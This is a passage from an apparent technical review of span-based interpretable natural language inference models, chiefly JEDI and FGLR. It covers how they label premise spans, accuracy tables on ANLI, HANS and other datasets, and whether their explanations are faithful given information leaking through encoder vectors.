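2. **First label.** A classifier predicts a label for the whole pair from the two marker vectors. If it predicts neutral, JEDI returns "neutral" and stops. Here it predicts entailment.
3. **Finding spans.** JEDI estimates which premise words begin a fact, such as "The" in clause 1, and pairs them with possible last words, such as "noon". It makes each span's vector from the vectors of its first and last words.
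4. **Labelling spans.** The same kind of classifier compares each span's vector with the start marker's vector. It might label clause 1 entailment and the other clauses neutral.
5. **Combining.** JEDI returns "entailment" only if the first label is entailment and at least one span has that label too. The rule for contradiction is the same. If the two steps disagree, it returns "neutral".

No dataset had the span labels JEDI needed, so Popovič and Färber generated them. They gave the language model Qwen2.5-32B a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and asked it to highlight the supporting or contradicting passages. Its highlights overlapped with Popovič and Färber's own by 69% (shared text divided by all text either had marked). That figure may be slightly too high, because they used hand-marked examples to choose among 15 models and 20 prompts. They then trained a classifier on the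 model's highlights and used it to locate the remaining facts, those from GPT-3, in the premises.

JEDI therefore learns to highlight the text that a language model outputs as the reason for a correct label. The supervised classifier in Yuan and colleagues' system learned similarly from people's choices. Unlike that classifier's spans, JEDI's can change the label.

The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of models built on the same large encoder, DeBERTa. All of them were trained on ANLI, a dataset of difficult pairs with premises of several sentences. The other three datasets in the table are used to test them on unfamiliar data.

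| Model | ANLI | ConTRoL | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 68.1 | 56.0 | 90.4 | 68.9 |
| JEDI with whole sentences | 67.9 | 57.6 | 90.6 | 67.8 |
| FGLR | 67.7 | 52.7 | 82.0 | 77.0 |
| JEDI | 65.6 | 54.3 | 87.7 | 73.7 |
| Hypothesis spans | 64.1 | 54.7 | 87.5 | 65.8 |
| Labels for single premise words | 65.8 | 46.3 | 88.8 | 65.3 |

Popovič and Färber emphasise JEDI's robustness to shortcuts. On HANS it scored 76.9%, while the model that labels single premise words, trained on the same highlights, scored only 33.0%. Dividing the premise into facts avoided the damage that training on highlights did to the word-level model, but JEDI still scored lower than the ordinary classifier, which gives no explanations and scored 79.1%. The whole-sentence version scored 83.1%, but this is little evidence about dividing premises, because HANS premises are single sentences.

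### Information from outside the span

Popovič and Färber call JEDI's predictions faithfully interpretable in the sense that each can be traced to a span. For neutral labels, which make up 43% of the ANLI pairs in their corpus, this is doubtful because JEDI often stops before it extracts anything. For the other labels, tracing a prediction to a span doesn't show that the span was enough to determine the label.

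The encoder reads both sentences before JEDI selects a span, so the vector for each premise word can contain information from any other word. Suppose JEDI labels the span "at noon" entailment. The span's vector might contain the meaning of "called off", just as the vector for "inspects" could in Jain and Wallace's recurrent models. The span classifier also uses the start marker's vector, from which JEDI computed the first label. In principle, the classifier could give any span that same label, regardless of the span's content.

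Experiments with parts of JEDI removed suggest that much of its accuracy comes from reading the full text. Accuracy on ANLI was 68.2% with only the first label, 59.7% with only the span labels, and 65.6% with both. The spans can change an answer only to "neutral". A direct test would be to encode the chosen span alone with the hypothesis and check whether the span's label stayed the same.

The model that labels hypothesis spans is much better protected against leakage. It masks the rest of the hypothesis before encoding, so the vector for "carrying a surfboard" can't contain the meaning of "in a wetsuit". The masks might still reveal the length of the hypothesis. In an earlier model by Wu and colleagues, the classifier for each span received the full premise and hypothesis, which allows the same leakage as in JEDI.

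| Model | What it reads before labelling a unit | How other text can affect the unit's label |
|---|---|---|
| Select-then-predict | The selected words | Through the selector's choice |
| Hypothesis spans | The premise and one hypothesis span | Hardly at all for the rest of the hypothesis |
| FGLR | One fact and the hypothesis | Through the language model that wrote the fact |
| JEDI | The whole pair | Through the encoder's vectors |

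Even without leakage, the rules explain only how the labels for the parts combine. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that each span's label is no easier to interpret than the output of any neural network, and that words associated with particular labels may still influence it. In the pair about the man inspecting a uniform, the model could flag "is sleeping" because it conflicts with the premise or because of the word "sleeping" alone, and the explanation would be the same. FGLR has a similar weakness, since it encodes every fact with the full hypothesis and could label any fact a contradiction because of that one word. Replacing the premise or fact with an unrelated one would show whether either model relies on the word alone.

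### The cost in accuracy

Jacovi and Goldberg compared select-then-predict models with classifiers of the same design that read the full text. Lei and colleagues' version made 7% to 160% more errors, depending on the dataset. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the extra errors to the selector summarising the text imperfectly, and they doubt that inference requires a summary.

The increase in errors has been smaller on inference data. By the same measure, the sparse attention of Bastings and colleagues added about 7% to the errors on SNLI, and labelling hypothesis spans added about 5%. On ANLI, JEDI added about 8% and FGLR about 1%. With a smaller encoder, FGLR beat the ordinary classifier by 60.7% to 58.5%, although it also used a much larger language model.

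Results on unfamiliar data are less consistent. FGLR made nearly twice as many errors as the ordinary classifier on RTE but did better on WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles. The whole-sentence version of JEDI lost almost no performance on ANLI and improved slightly on ConTRoL and RTE, so it may be the better choice if readers don't need an extract shorter than a sentence.
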